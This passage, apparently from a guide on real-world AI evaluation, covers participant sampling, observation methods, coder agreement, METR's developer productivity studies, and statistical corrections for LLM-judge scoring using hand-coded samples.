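An invitation to "help test our new AI assistant" mostly attracts people who like AI assistants. Suppose a council gives 200 caseworkers a tool that drafts letters. The 140 who use it regularly save 20 minutes a day, and the other 60 avoid it. A study of volunteers would probably report a saving of about 20 minutes. If the council then makes the tool compulsory, and the 60 lose 10 minutes a day rewriting its drafts, the average saving is only 11 minutes.

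The evaluator can reduce this bias by picking people from the staff list and inviting them to a study of letter writing, mentioning the AI tool only later in the invitation. If the logs show who uses the tool, she can recruit 12 regular users and 12 people who rarely open it. The rare users are then half of her sample but 30% of the staff, so she has to weight the results. She can watch the rare users write letters in their usual way, ask why they avoid the tool, and have them try it on an invented case. Some will have a good reason, such as a mistake the tool once made in a letter to a client.

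She should also record refusals. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers about AI, roughly 2% of the people it emailed replied, while a much larger share of its own staff and their contacts did. Asking people who decline a short question, such as whether they use AI at work, gives some idea of how they differ from those who agree.

### The number of participants

If a problem affects a share p of users, the chance that one participant doesn't run into it is 1 − p, and the chance that none of n participants runs into it is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

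| Share of users affected | Chance of seeing it with 5 people | Chance of seeing it with 20 people | People needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 84% | over 99% | 9 |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | 29 |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 59 |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 299 |

For rare problems, 3/p is a good estimate of the values in the last column. The formula uses the number of people, so several sessions with one person count as one participant.

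The 31% comes from Jakob Nielsen and Thomas Landauer, who fitted this formula to data from several software projects in 1993. It was the average chance that one user would reveal a given problem. Nielsen later popularised the conclusion that five users are enough for a usability test, and many designers still follow it.

Other researchers soon disputed the rule. In 2001, Jared Spool and Will Schroeder reported on 49 people shopping on four websites and estimated that finding 85% of the problems would take considerably more than five users per site. Laura Faulkner tested 60 people in 2003 and drew random groups of five from them. The average group found about 85% of the problems, as Nielsen would have predicted, but one group found only 55%.

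An average of 31% can also mislead when some problems are common and others rare. If half the problems affect 57% of users and half affect 5%, the average is still 31%. Five people will find nearly all the common problems but only 23% of the rare ones, or 61% overall. Nielsen defended small tests by arguing that designers should run several and fix what they find between them. That approach is sensible for a website with obvious faults, but it doesn't help someone who has to certify that a serious fault is absent.

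The rule works even less well for AI systems, because their answers to the same request vary. If a chatbot gives a misleading answer in 10% of sessions, and that answer would mislead 31% of people, the evaluator will see someone misled in only 3.1% of sessions. She needs 96 participants, with one session each, for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. If she plants the misleading answer in every session, she needs nine.

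### The length of the observation

In a one-hour session, an observer can see someone misread an answer but can't see a habit form. The formula also applies to days of observation. If a caseworker does something once in 20 working days on average, an observer who spends five days with her has only a 23% chance of seeing it.

*Real-World AI Evaluation* cites a 2026 workplace study as an example of what longer observation can reveal. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye studied a US technology company with about 200 employees for eight months, observing in person two days a week and interviewing staff. Employees worked on several AI-assisted tasks at once and took on work outside their old job descriptions, and their days became more intense and more fragmented. Someone who knew only what the AI tools could do might have expected them to free up time.

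A test that timed single tasks would have missed this. An employee who finishes a report in half the time looks more productive, but an observer who stays after she finishes can see her spend the time she saved on a colleague's job. The study covered only one company and had no comparison group, though, and work can become more intense for other reasons, such as a deadline or a hiring freeze. A company can separate the tool's effect from these other causes by first giving the tool to a randomly chosen half of its teams and observing all of them.

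An evaluator who can't spend eight months observing can spread her visits out. Observing the same person for one day in each of the first, fourth and twelfth weeks shows more about habits than observing them for three days in a row.

### What each method catches and changes

For each session, the evaluator should record the task, when it started and ended, the system version, all messages, any checks the person made, interruptions, and the finished work. No single method captures all of this, and most methods affect the behaviour she wants to study.

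| Method | What it catches | What it misses | How it changes behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen recording | Every action on the screen, with exact times | Thoughts, paper notes, phones, conversations | People may work more diligently or avoid private browsing |
| Thinking aloud | Doubts and reasons as they arise | Whatever people don't notice or are too busy to mention | People often work more slowly |
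| Diary | Events over weeks, including those away from the desk | Small, forgotten or embarrassing events | People start to notice their own habits |
| Interview | Reasons, feelings and history | Exact times and unnoticed behaviour | It can't change work already done, but people may tidy up their account |
| Logs | All use of one program, for months and at low cost | Everything outside that program | Little, unless people worry about who reads them |

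When participants think aloud, the instructions they are given can affect how well they do the task. Mark Fox, Anders Ericsson and Ryan Best combined 94 studies in 2011 and found that people who simply voiced their thoughts did as well as people who worked in silence, though they tended to take longer. Having to explain what they were doing improved people's performance. An evaluator who asks "Why do you trust that answer?" may therefore prompt the checking she is trying to measure. She can instead play the recording back to the participant afterwards and ask about particular moments, although people sometimes invent reasons for things they did without thinking.

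Diaries have a similar effect to the notes FRAME's participants write about their own sessions. Diaries are useful for recording events too rare to watch for, such as a client complaining about an AI-drafted letter.

Logs can show effects on people whom an observer isn't watching. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million work events at 718 firms, including code changes and calendar entries, and compared firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made programmers more productive, but the firms' software output didn't rise to match. After firms adopted AI agents, colleagues took longer to review each other's code and sent more of it back for revision. An observer sitting beside the programmer would have seen the faster coding but missed the slower review. But the logs don't show whether the reviewers were catching bad code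 or struggling to understand code that nobody had written by hand. To find out, someone would have to observe the reviewers too.

### Consent and surveillance

A recording made for research looks the same as one made to monitor staff, and an employee may not feel free to refuse when a manager asks her to agree to be recorded. European data protection authorities therefore rarely accept employees' consent as a legal basis for monitoring, so employers there usually need another one. Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has also banned software that infers workers' emotions from biometric data such as facial expressions, except for medical or safety reasons. An evaluator in the EU can't use such software to score frustration from webcam footage.

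Whatever the law requires, Waters, in *Human Subjects Research*, recommends the safeguards of research on human subjects even where nobody has to approve the study. In a workplace, the evaluator can take several precautions:

- Recruit staff herself, without telling managers who agreed or refused.
- Keep the recordings outside the company, and give the employer only results for groups of, say, ten or more.
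- Get a written promise from the employer not to use the study for appraisals or discipline.
- Provide a pause button, and delete recordings on an agreed date.
- Use invented cases, or blur the screen, when clients or colleagues who haven't agreed would appear.
- Decide beforehand what she will do if a recording shows a serious risk to a client.

Some data is lost when people pause the recording. If people pause more often when they use AI, the recordings will understate how long they spend with it, so the software should log the length of every pause.

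These precautions also make the data more accurate. Anthropic (2025) interviewed 1,000 people in a range of occupations, and 69% mentioned the social stigma of using AI at work. One fact-checker told nobody about using it. Someone like that may stop using a private chatbot account while the camera is on.

### Agreement between coders

Two people should independently code at least some of the same recordings. The percentage on which they agree is easy to calculate but overstates how reliable the coding is, because coders agree on some cases by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

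Suppose two coders watch 100 clips and decide whether the caseworker checked the AI's draft against the client's file.

| | Coder B: checked | Coder B: didn't check |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: checked** | 20 | 10 |
| **Coder A: didn't check** | 10 | 60 |

The two coders agree on 80 of the 100 clips. Each coder chose "checked" for 30% of the clips, so by chance both would choose it 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time and both would choose "didn't check" 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 58%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52. On a widely used scale, this is "moderate" agreement, but the scale's cut-off points are arbitrary.

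Percentage agreement is even more misleading for rare behaviour. Suppose two coders each find five clips in which a caseworker pastes a client's personal details into the chatbot, but only one of those clips is found by both. They agree on 92 of 100 clips, yet kappa is only 0.16. The evaluator should publish the whole table, since it shows that the coders found mostly different cases.

When kappa is low, the coders should discuss the clips they disagree on, rewrite the definition and test it on new clips, because with the old ones they may remember what they settled on. Agreement can be misleading when recordings are divided into short steps. If a programmer reads for nine of ten minutes, two coders who label every ten seconds will agree on most of the 60 labels without much skill. Checking whether they agree on when she started and stopped reading is more informative.

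### METR's study of experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) combined a randomised trial with screen recordings, interviews, surveys and notes. The 16 developers recruited were regular contributors to large open-source projects. They had worked on their project for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour, or about $74,000 for roughly 490 hours of work.

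The developers listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and split up any that would take more than two hours. They forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI on each task only after these steps, so AI couldn't influence what counted as a task. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and mostly chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

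Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. This estimate adjusts for task difficulty, because the tasks where AI was allowed happened to be slightly harder according to the developers' own forecasts. Without the adjustment, they took 34% longer on average.

| | Estimated change in time when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
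| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Economists' forecast (34 people) | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast (54 people) | −38% |
| Measured result | +19% |

For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers believed afterwards that they had needed 80 minutes with AI, but they had actually needed 119.

To find out how developers spent their time, the researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds, using 27 categories. They excluded recordings with technical faults, forbidden AI use or times that didn't match the developer's report. This left 84 hours from 74 tasks. AI was allowed in 44 of them and forbidden in the other 30.

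The recordings ruled out some simple explanations for the slowdown. Developers used AI in about 84% of the recorded tasks where it was allowed, and in only 3 of the 54 where it wasn't. Timing the tasks from the recordings gave a slowdown of 25%, almost the same as the 24% from developers' own reports on those tasks, so misreported hours didn't explain it.

With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output, 4% waiting for it, and some on prompts. They were also idle somewhat more often. These percentages don't explain the slowdown. A recording of someone reviewing code doesn't show whether the review was necessary, and a developer whose screen is idle may be thinking or looking at a phone.

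For causes, Becker and colleagues turned to the interviews, surveys and comparisons between groups of tasks. They considered 21 possible factors and found some evidence for five:

- Developers were too optimistic about AI, and so may have used it when it didn't help.
- They already knew their projects very well.
- The projects were large and complex.
- The AI's output was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.
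- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects.

The researchers found evidence against six factors, and the other ten remained unclear. They call this analysis speculative because the study was too small to compare subgroups reliably. For example, the only developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience seemed to work about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer told the researchers that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. Including him would reduce the speed-up among developers with more than 50 hours of experience to roughly zero.

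The recordings also couldn't show why the developers thought they had been faster. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study, so they may have mistaken easier work for faster work.

### What METR has found since

METR began a second study in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, and published the results in February 2026. The original developers now took 18% less time with AI (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

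METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer didn't finish any of the tasks he had to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

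Suppose, for example, that a developer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on 60 of them and 80% on the other 40, so it saves 38% of the time overall. If he submits only the first 60, the study will measure a saving of 10%.

Developers using agents also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they often worked on something else while the agent was busy.

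METR has since tried methods that don't require people to give up AI. In its survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median answers to questions about the value of the work were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier study, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven respondents answered ten times or more to at least two questions about value. METR could check public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the change.

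METR studied logs of 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff in January 2026, using an LLM judge to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 times to 13 times, depending on the person. METR treats these figures as rough upper limits, partly because people with AI do things they would otherwise have skipped. This was true of nearly half of the eight pieces of work it checked. The sessions also leave out the rest of the day. Someone who codes four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings is at most 2.5 times as productive that day. In another analysis, METR raised a similar doubt about an estimate that Claude cuts the time for a task by 80%, because the estimate is based on requests people chose to bring to Claude, which may not be typical of their work.

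The newest design gives every participant AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. With this design, nobody has to work without AI or can hold back a task. But the pilot covers only one task and doesn't measure how much either model helps compared with no AI.

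METR has also studied a whole company, Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small team spent 11 weeks examining the company's performance data and staff surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes as most informative.

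The 19% slowdown is therefore a result about experts using early-2025 tools on code they knew well, and it doesn't measure the effect of AI on programmers today. METR itself believes developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026. The gap between how fast people felt and how fast they were is more likely to have lasted, because it doesn't depend on a particular model, but the direct evidence for it comes from only 16 people. Evaluators who want to know whether a tool saves time need to measure the time, because participants' estimates show only what they believe.

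### Interviews conducted by AI

Observation studies rarely cover more than a few dozen people, because someone has to watch them. Interviews have a similar limit, which Anthropic has tried to remove with Anthropic Interviewer, a tool that has its model Claude ask the questions. In the first test in 2025, it interviewed 1,250 people for 10 to 15 minutes each. Of these, 1,000 came from many occupations, 125 were scientists and 125 worked in creative professions. One interviewer doing eight interviews a day would have needed about seven months. In a later project, Anthropic collected answers from almost 81,000 people in 159 countries and 70 languages.

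The interview process has three stages. First, researchers set the goals, Claude drafts a plan with questions, and the researchers edit it. Claude then holds each interview as a live chat, choosing follow-up questions based on the answers. Finally, a researcher and the tool analyse the transcripts together, while separate software groups recurring themes and counts how many people raised each one. Participants in the first test agreed to have their transcripts published, so other researchers can check the analysis. However, a detailed account of an unusual job may identify someone even without a name.

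An AI interviewer can ask follow-up questions such as "What did you do then?" thousands of times, which a questionnaire can't do well. These questions bring up reasons and experiences that the researchers hadn't thought of. But the answers are still people's own accounts of their work. Of the general sample, 86% said that AI saves them time, and METR's developers would have said the same even while it was slowing them down.

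Anthropic's interviews and its conversation logs differ on how people use AI. In the interviews, 65% of participants described AI's main role as helping them with a task, and 35% as doing the task for them. In a separate analysis of conversations with Claude, the shares were 47% and 49%. People may see their use as more collaborative than it is, or they may rework Claude's answers after the chat ends, which the logs don't record. The two samples also contained different people, and one figure counts people while the other counts tasks, so a few heavy users who delegate a lot could account for part of the gap. An observer watching 30 of the participants at work could have told which explanation was right.

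The creative professionals gave a similar hint in their interviews. All 125 said they wanted to stay in control of their work, yet many admitted that AI sometimes made the creative decisions, and they could only report the cases they had noticed.

The sample is another weakness. Anthropic recruited the first participants through crowdwork platforms, and people who dislike chatbots may not want to be interviewed by one. According to Anthropic, the version for Claude's users is available on personal plans but not on Claude for Work, so it misses many people who use Claude through their employer. To hear from people who avoid AI, an evaluator should offer them a human interviewer.

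AI interviews would be more useful if they started from a record of the work. A participant could record one task and then talk to an AI interviewer that has the recording and can ask why she deleted the second paragraph of the draft. To find out how much people leave out of their interviews, the evaluator could plant an error in 60 such sessions, ask each participant whether anything went wrong, and compare the answers with the recordings. If 30 people leave the error in and only 6 of them mention a problem, interviews alone would miss 80% of these cases.

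## Combining the two sets of results

A combined study produces traces from both people and scripted runs, usually more than anyone can read, so an LLM judge has to do most of the scoring. A difference in scores between the two sets may therefore come from the judge as well as from the people.

### The four-way comparison

FRAME's plan to have both people and an LLM judge score each arm, set out in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, gives the evaluator four sets of results to compare. The transport company from the earlier example might ask whether each session produces a delivery notice that a customer could use. Suppose it gets these results:

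| Sessions with a usable notice | Scored by people | Scored by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted runs | 90% | 91% |
| Human sessions | 70% | 78% |

According to the human scorers, the success rate falls from 90% to 70% when people take part. This 20-point drop is the effect of real use if both arms had the same scenarios and system version. The judge's error, the difference between the two scores in each row, is 1 point for scripted runs and 8 points for human sessions. An evaluator with only the judge's scores would see a 13-point drop and underestimate the effect of real use by about a third.

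A script can't show over-reliance, so the evaluator has only two scores for it, one from the human scorers and one from the judge, both for human sessions. She can use them only to check the judge. The human scorers and the judge need the same material. If the scorers have a screen recording and the judge has only the chat, the difference between their scores will also reflect what the chat leaves out.

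A judge's errors don't necessarily cancel out over many sessions. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested a judge that accepts or rejects answers after reading a few worked examples. The answers stayed the same, and only the balance of accepted and rejected examples changed. When most examples were acceptances, measured accuracy rose by as much as 26.8 percentage points. When most were rejections, the judge still tracked human opinion. Balancing the examples removed the inflation, but the judge remained unreliable on individual answers. The experiment covered only one judge, so others may behave differently.

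### Correcting the judge with a small coded sample

Suppose a judge reads 10,000 human sessions and flags over-reliance in 12% of them. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from 11.4% to 12.6%, but it doesn't account for the judge's mistakes, so the evaluator picks 200 of the sessions at random and has people code them without seeing the judge's labels.

| | Judge flags | Judge doesn't flag | Total |
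|---|---|---|---|
| **People flag** | 20 | 16 | 36 |
| **People don't flag** | 6 | 158 | 164 |
| **Total** | 26 | 174 | 200 |

People flag 18% of the sample and the judge flags 13%, so the judge's rate is 5 points too low. Adding this difference to the judge's rate for all the sessions gives the corrected estimate:

corrected rate = judge's rate in all sessions + (people's rate in the sample − judge's rate in the sample)

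= 0.12 + (0.18 − 0.13) = 0.17

To find the standard error, the evaluator subtracts the judge's label from the human label in each coded session, counting a flag as 1 and no flag as 0. Sixteen sessions have a difference of 1, six have a difference of −1 and the other 178 have a difference of 0. These differences have a mean of 0.05 and a variance of 0.11 − 0.05² = 0.1075, so the standard error is √(0.1075/200), or about 2.3 percentage points. The 200 human labels alone would give an estimate of 18% with a standard error of √(0.18 × 0.82/200), or 2.7 points. The corrected estimate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12.5% to 21.5%, which excludes the judge's original 12%.

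Survey statisticians call this design two-phase sampling. They take an easy measurement of everyone in a large group, then a more laborious one of a random subset. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, traces the formula to a 1976 paper on surveys. Machine-learning researchers reintroduced it in 2023 as prediction-powered inference (PPI). *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) makes the same connection and also relates the method to control variates, a standard way of reducing noise in simulations.

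A poor judge makes the corrected estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that for yes-or-no labels this is true at any sample size. The correction treats the human labels as the truth, so it requires good ones.

### How much the judge adds

The basic formula gives the judge's labels full weight, which isn't always best. A more general version starts from the human labels and adds a weight, λ:

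corrected rate = people's rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in all sessions − judge's rate in the sample)

With λ = 1 this is the formula above, and with λ = 0 it doesn't use the judge's labels. The best λ is the covariance of the human and judge labels divided by the variance of the judge's labels, which in the example is 0.0766/0.1131, or 0.68. The estimate then becomes 17.3%, with a standard error of 2.2 points.

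The evaluator can express the gain as the number of hand-coded sessions that would give the same precision without a judge. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends calculating this before the study with the formula

effective sample size = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

where n is the number of hand-coded sessions, N is the total, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. Here ρ is 0.59 and ρ² is 0.35, so the 200 sessions are worth about 305. If coding a session takes 15 minutes, the judge has saved about 26 hours.

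Having the judge score more sessions soon stops helping, and improving the judge would help much more. Even if the judge scored a million sessions, the 200 in the human sample would be only as informative as 308. The gain can never exceed 1/(1 − ρ²), about 1.5 here, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the human sample.

| Squared correlation between judge and people (ρ²) | What 200 coded sessions out of 10,000 are worth |
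|---|---|
| 0.20 | 249 |
| 0.35 | 305 |
| 0.60 | 485 |
| 0.80 | 926 |

Arawjo suggests, based on simulations, aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and dropping the judge if ρ² is below 0.2. The judge in the example falls between these thresholds. It is worth using if the sessions and the judge already exist, but probably not if setting them up would take weeks.

Better human coding also increases the savings possible from an automatic judge. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, proved that no other unbiased method using the same scores has a lower worst-case variance. But when they applied the method to summaries and answers to questions, they saved only 7–13% of the cost of human scoring. The automatic scores of the time were crude, and the human ratings were noisy. If two people would label the same session differently,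 even a perfect judge can't predict which label it will get. When Chaganty and colleagues measured how much editing a summary needed, instead of asking people to rate it, the variance between raters fell to a third. An evaluator whose judge correlates weakly with the human labels should therefore check her coding definitions as well as the judge's prompt.

### How many sessions to code by hand

The right share depends on the relative costs. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derived this rule for a fixed budget:

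share to code by hand = √( (cost of judging / cost of coding) × D / (V − D) )

For yes-or-no labels, D is the share of sessions on which the judge and the coder disagree, and V is the variance of the human labels. In the example, D is 22/200 = 0.11 and V is 0.18 × 0.82 = 0.1476. If coding a session costs 100 times as much as judging it, the evaluator should code about 17% by hand. If it costs 1,000 times as much, she should code about 5%. When D is close to or greater than V, she should code every session by hand and drop the judge.

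She doesn't have to match the share exactly. If coding costs $10 a session and judging costs one cent, judging 10,000 sessions and coding 200 costs $2,100. Under the rule, she would spend the same money on judging about 3,800 sessions and coding 206, but the standard error would hardly change.

The cost of the sessions matters more. The rule sets this cost at zero, which is roughly right for a company's existing logs. If the evaluator has to pay each participant $5, every extra session costs $5.01 instead of one cent, and under the rule she should code every session by hand with this judge. Judges are therefore most useful when a large collection of traces already exists, and less useful when the evaluator has to recruit a person for each one.

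The evaluator doesn't know D and V before coding begins, so she needs a pilot or figures from a similar study to estimate them. If she also uses the pilot sessions to improve the judge's prompt, she has to leave them out of the correction. Arawjo compares reusing them to p-hacking, because a judge adjusted to fit the coded sessions will look more accurate on them than it is on the rest. He recommends at least 30 hand-coded sessions for each group in a comparison, and his software does not calculate a correction with fewer than 15.

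The evaluator can also code difficult sessions more often, an idea that Mozer traces to a 1934 paper by the statistician Jerzy Neyman. Suppose the judge disagrees with people on 2% of short sessions and 20% of long ones, and half the sessions are of each kind. The rule by Angelopoulos and colleagues makes the sampling rate proportional to the square root of the disagreement rate, so she would code long sessions about three times as often as short ones. With 200 coded sessions, this would cut the variance by about a fifth. She still has to choose sessions at random within each group and weight each coded session by the inverse of its chance of selection.

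### A separate correction for each arm

In the transport example, the judge was 8 points too generous with human sessions and 1 point too generous with scripted runs. An evaluator might code the same number of sessions from each arm and calculate a single average error of 4.5 points. Subtracting this from both of the judge's scores gives 86.5% for scripted runs and 73.5% for human sessions. The gap is still 13 points when it should be 20, because she lowered both scores by the same amount.

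Mozer proves that the bias from a shared correction equals the difference between the judge's errors in the two arms. Coding more sessions doesn't reduce this bias, but correcting each arm with its own coded sample removes it. The same applies to comparisons between age groups, languages or versions of a system.

This step is necessary even when the judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo shows why with 860 real student essays on four topics. Trained human raters had found no significant difference in quality between the topics (p = 0.47), but the average scores from six language models showed a highly significant one (p = 0.0002). The models had overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale and underrated those on another by 0.06. Yet their agreement with people was 0.66, conventionally called "substantial", on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses.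 After Arawjo corrected the models' scores on each topic using 30 human-scored essays, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). When he repeated this with 300 random selections of essays, the corrected test gave a false positive in 5% of them, the expected rate for a test at the 5% level.

In his simulations with rating scales, false alarms were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, probably because a judge with little random error makes even a small systematic bias look significant.

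The opposite mistake occurs in another of Arawjo's examples, which uses artificial data. A judge that scores long answers higher finds no benefit from a change that makes answers shorter and better.

### Sessions and people

Like visits to the same clinician in Nairobi, sessions with the same person resemble each other, so they carry less information than independent ones. The intraclass correlation measures how alike sessions from the same user are, from 0 if they are no more alike than any others to 1 if they are identical. When each user contributes the same number of sessions,

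effective number of sessions = total sessions / (1 + (sessions per user − 1) × intraclass correlation)

If 50 users have 20 sessions each and the correlation between sessions from the same user is 0.3, the 1,000 sessions give as much information as 1,000/6.7, or about 149, independent sessions. With 100 sessions per user, that number would rise only to 163, and it could not exceed 167 however many sessions these 50 people had. If 200 people had five sessions each, the same total of 1,000 would be equivalent to 455 independent sessions.

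How much this matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Mozer distinguishes between estimates for a fixed set of cases and estimates for the wider population from which the cases came. The standard error of 2.3 points in the over-reliance example applies only to the 10,000 sessions. A school that wants to know how often its students over-relied on a chatbot last term can use that figure, but a developer who wants to know about future users has to allow for the chance that this group was unusual. With an intraclass correlation of 0.3, the standard error rises to 2.5 points if the sessions came from 500 people with 20 sessions each, and to 3.8 points if they came from 50 people with 200 each.

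When users have different numbers of sessions, the evaluator also has to decide whether to average over sessions or over users. Suppose 10 people have 91 sessions each and over-rely on the AI in half of their combined 910 sessions, while 90 people have one session each and never over-rely. Over-reliance then occurs in 45.5% of all 1,000 sessions, but the average user's rate is only 5%. The evaluator can report both, since the session rate is more useful for estimating the number of incidents and the user average is more useful for describing a typical user.

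### Failures too rare to observe

Evaluators need scripted runs to measure rare failures, because a few hundred human sessions may not contain any. If n independent runs produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, the same formula as for the number of participants. The limit is about 1.5% after 200 runs without a failure and about 0.1% after 3,000. Three failures in 3,000 runs would give a best estimate of 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02% to 0.29%.

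The runs have to be independent here too. If she repeats each of 30 scenarios 100 times, and runs of the same scenario have an intraclass correlation of 0.3, the 3,000 runs give only as much information as about 98 independent runs. The upper limit is then roughly 3%.

The judge can also miss failures. If it catches only 56% of them, as the one in the over-reliance example did, the upper limit on the failure rate after 3,000 runs without a flag is about 0.18%. A random hand-coded sample won't reveal how many failures the judge misses, because the sample will probably contain no failures. The evaluator can instead mix 60 known failures into the traces. If the judge finds all 60, it probably misses fewer than 5% of failures like those, though it may still miss kinds she didn't think of.

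Suppose researchers then show a dangerous answer to 60 people in a sandbox, and 18 (30%) say they would follow it. Multiplying 30% by the upper limit of 0.1% gives 0.03% of sessions, or 300 per million. The 95% confidence interval for the 30% runs from about 19% to 43%, so a cautious evaluator would plan for 430 per million. Both figures assume that the chatbot fails no more often with real users' messages than with scripted ones, and that people would act in real life as they said they would in the sandbox.

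### The need for a random sample

The correction works because the sessions that people code are representative of the rest. If coders check only the sessions the judge flagged, they will find that about 77% of the flags are right (20 of 26) and may conclude that the true rate is 77% of 12%, or 9%. They won't see the cases the judge missed, so they will lower an estimate that was already too low. Coding only the sessions that participants complained about has a similar effect, because people who don't notice a wrong answer don't complain.

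A change of judge during the study can also make the correction wrong. Providers sometimes update their models without notice, as Mozer points out, so scoring errors in March may differ from those in June. The safest remedy is to rescore everything with one version of the model before calculating the correction.

The evaluator can partly check whether the sample is representative by comparing the judge's labels inside and outside it. In the example, the judge flagged 13% of the coded sessions and 12% of the full set, a difference that chance could easily explain. If it had flagged 25% of the coded sessions, she would have reason to suspect a problem with how they were selected. Mozer also suggests testing an outcome that shouldn't differ between groups. If a corrected comparison finds a difference, something is wrong with the scoring or the sample.

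*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a method that is less sensitive to how the coded sessions were chosen. It estimates the judge's rates of missed cases and false alarms, then uses them to correct the share of sessions the judge flagged. In the example, the judge caught 55.6% of real cases and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the others, so the estimate is (0.12 − 0.037)/(0.556 − 0.037), or about 16%. This estimate can be correct even if over-reliance is more common in the coded sessions than in the rest, provided that the judge makes each kind of error at the same rate in both. With this judge, the standard error is about 3.5 points, which is worse than using the 200 human labels alone, so the method is better suited to a more accurate judge.

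None of these methods can turn scripted runs into evidence about people. Suppose the judge finds a problem in 2% of 10,000 scripted runs, and in 200 human sessions, people find problems in 5 percentage points more of the sessions than the judge does. Adding the two gives 7%, but this figure doesn't describe either the scripted runs or the human sessions, because it adds the judge's error on conversations with people to a rate from runs that contain no people.

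An evaluator can legitimately use scripted results to help estimate how people would do. With 10,000 scenarios, the evaluator could run them all by script, give a random 200 to participants, and treat the scripted result on each scenario as a prediction of what happens with a person. The correction then gives an estimate of how people would do across all 10,000. The gain again depends on the correlation between scripted and human results. If ρ is 0.2, the estimate is only as precise as one from 208 human sessions alone. In the Oxford medical trial, the models' benchmark scores were largely uncorrelated with how participants did, so an evaluator shouldn't expect much gain.

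The correction also can't make up for the absence of people who declined to take part.

### Pooling real and simulated participants

Some researchers want to apply the same correction to simulated people. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) introduced a method for social science in which human responses are the standard and a language model's predictions are additional, possibly inaccurate observations. The model first predicts how each human participant will respond, given their background and what the study shows them. It then does the same for a much larger number of hypothetical participants. The researchers compare the first set of predictions with the participants' actual responses to measure the model's errors, and use those errors to correct the estimate from the second set.

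Combining the two sets of results is safer than replacing people with a model. Researchers often show that a model reproduces some known human results and then use it alone on a related question. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) explains why good average accuracy isn't enough. If the model's errors differ between the groups being compared, they can create an effect or hide one. In a simulation the paper cites, labels that were 90% accurate produced estimates that were off by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. The paper also cites a comparison with 156 published experiments, in which language models found significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

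The mixed design avoids this problem if several assumptions hold:

- The hypothetical participants have the same mix of backgrounds and tasks as the human ones, or the researchers adjust for the differences.
- The model didn't learn from the responses it is predicting. Otherwise it will look more accurate than it is.
- The human participants represent the people the study is about. Adding 100,000 simulated adults to 200 student volunteers doesn't make the result apply to adults in general.
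- There are enough human participants to measure the model's errors reliably.

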